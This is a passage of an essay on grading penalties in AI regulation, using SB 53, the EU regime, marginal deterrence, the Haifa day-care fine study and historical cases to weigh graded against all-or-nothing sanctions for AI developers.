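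Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to start with persuasion because many firms will comply if someone explains the problem, and punishing them at once turns them into opponents. They kept tougher sanctions in reserve because other firms will exploit a regulator who can only ask politely. Even a firm that is only being persuaded has to believe that the regulator could impose the most severe sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator with such sanctions would seldom need them.

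The EU's regime has most of these levels of enforcement, from informal dialogue to removal from the market. SB 53 has fewer. Only the Attorney General can recover its penalties, and only by suing, so no agency can issue a small fine for a late document. He can write a letter or negotiate a settlement, but if a firm refuses to comply over a minor breach, he must either sue or do nothing.

California's top level is also low if it consists only of SB 53's penalty. For a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, the maximum of $1 million is about 13 minutes of revenue. The Senate bill's $250,000 a day would be a little over three minutes of each day's revenue, and the EU's 3% ceiling would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. A firm might still fear a California lawsuit because of the publicity, the documents it would have to hand over or the effect on investors, but those consequences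 don't depend much on how SB 53 grades severity.

Escalation also takes time. Four months passed between the Hugging Face attack and California's suit, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that time. That pace may be acceptable for a late report, but when a safeguard against catastrophic misuse fails, the regulator should start with one of its most severe measures.

### Why the next step has to cost more

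A graded penalty also gives firms that have already broken a rule a reason not to commit a worse offence. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and it requires penalties to rise with the seriousness of the offence. George Stigler wrote in 1970 that a thief who would lose his hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand.

Suppose a developer must give outside testers 20 working days with a new model, but a contract obliges it to release the model after 18, so it cannot fully comply. Each day of testing costs it $2 million in lost sales. If the fine is $50 million for any shortfall, the developer pays the same fine after three days of testing as after 18, and stopping at three saves it $30 million. If the fine is instead $3 million for each missing day, each extra day of testing costs $2 million but saves $3 million in fines, so the developer tests until day 18, 15 days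 longer than under the flat fine, and pays $6 million.

This works only while the penalty can keep rising. Under SB 53, a court that awards the full $1 million for a fairly serious breach cannot impose more for a worse one unless it counts more violations. The cap therefore weakens marginal deterrence for the most serious breaches. The example also assumes that the regulator will discover the missing days. If the developer could hide them, it would also compare the fine with the cost of concealment.

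### Whether grading turns a breach into a price

The best-known evidence against graded penalties comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have started seeing the extra care as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

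An AI developer might also treat a scale of penalties as a list of prices. If a missing safety report usually brings a $200,000 fine, a manager can include that figure in the launch budget. But parents in the Haifa study paid the same fine for being eleven minutes late as for being an hour late, so the study is evidence against small fines, whether flat or graded. A firm can treat a flat fine as a price too, and that is worse for the public because the firm pays the same amount however large the breach.

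Regulators can make it harder for a firm to simply pay for a breach by requiring it to correct the breach even after it has paid the fine, and by fining repeat violations more heavily. New York's amended law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither measure would do much to deter a firm with $40 billion in revenue. Where a breach could be catastrophic, the firm should not be able to pay and carry on. Regulators should order it to stop, with penalties that keep growing if it ignores the order.

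Grading also gives firms a reason to aim just under each threshold. If a report counts as seriously late after ten days, many firms will probably file on the ninth. An all-or-nothing rule has the same problem at the deadline, where the whole penalty depends on a single threshold. A penalty that rises a little each day gives firms less reason to aim for any particular date. Categories with large jumps in penalty between them are easier for officials to apply, but firms gain more by gaming them.

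The hardest objection to answer seems to be that grades help regulators avoid decisions. An official who doesn't want a fight with a powerful company can call its conduct "partially compliant", ask for improvements and review the matter next year. The American nuclear regulator made a similarly moderate-looking compromise over when to inspect the Davis-Besse plant, and the reactor kept running with a hole in its lid.

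One remedy is to attach a deadline to every grade short of full compliance. For example, a regulator could have 90 days to accept that the firm has fixed the problem, move to a stronger measure, or publish its reasons for doing neither. The official responsible would still have some discretion but would have to sign any decision to do nothing.

### What happens when the only sanction is too severe

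All-or-nothing rules can also produce inaction. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was punishable by death, and juries that didn't want to hang a thief often falsely valued the goods at 39 shillings.

An AI regulator whose only sanction was to ban a model would face the same temptation. Millions of people and businesses might depend on the model, so the regulator would be unlikely to ban it over a thin copyright summary and would probably decide that the summary was good enough. The developer would know this and have little reason to write a better one.

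A smaller fine can have a higher expected value than a larger one if officials are more willing to impose it. Suppose a regulator could fine a firm $1.2 billion for an incomplete document, but would do so in only one case in a thousand. The expected fine is $1.2 million. A $20 million fine imposed in three cases out of ten has an expected value of $6 million, five times as much.

An all-or-nothing rule also gives a firm no credit for getting better. A developer that reports 10% of its incidents and one that reports 90% are both in breach. If both face the same penalty, the first gains nothing by improving unless it reaches 100%, and when incidents are hard to detect, it may never be sure that it has. It may reasonably decide to spend its money on lawyers rather than on better reporting.

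Giving credit for improvement can favor firms with poor records, because they can improve more easily than firms with good ones. If one firm goes from reporting 10% of its incidents to 40% while another stays at 90%, the first has improved more, but the second is still much more reliable. To account for this, a regulator can base the penalty on the share of incidents a firm still leaves unreported, with a limited reduction for recent progress. The firm at 40% would then pay less than the year before, but more than the firm at 90%.
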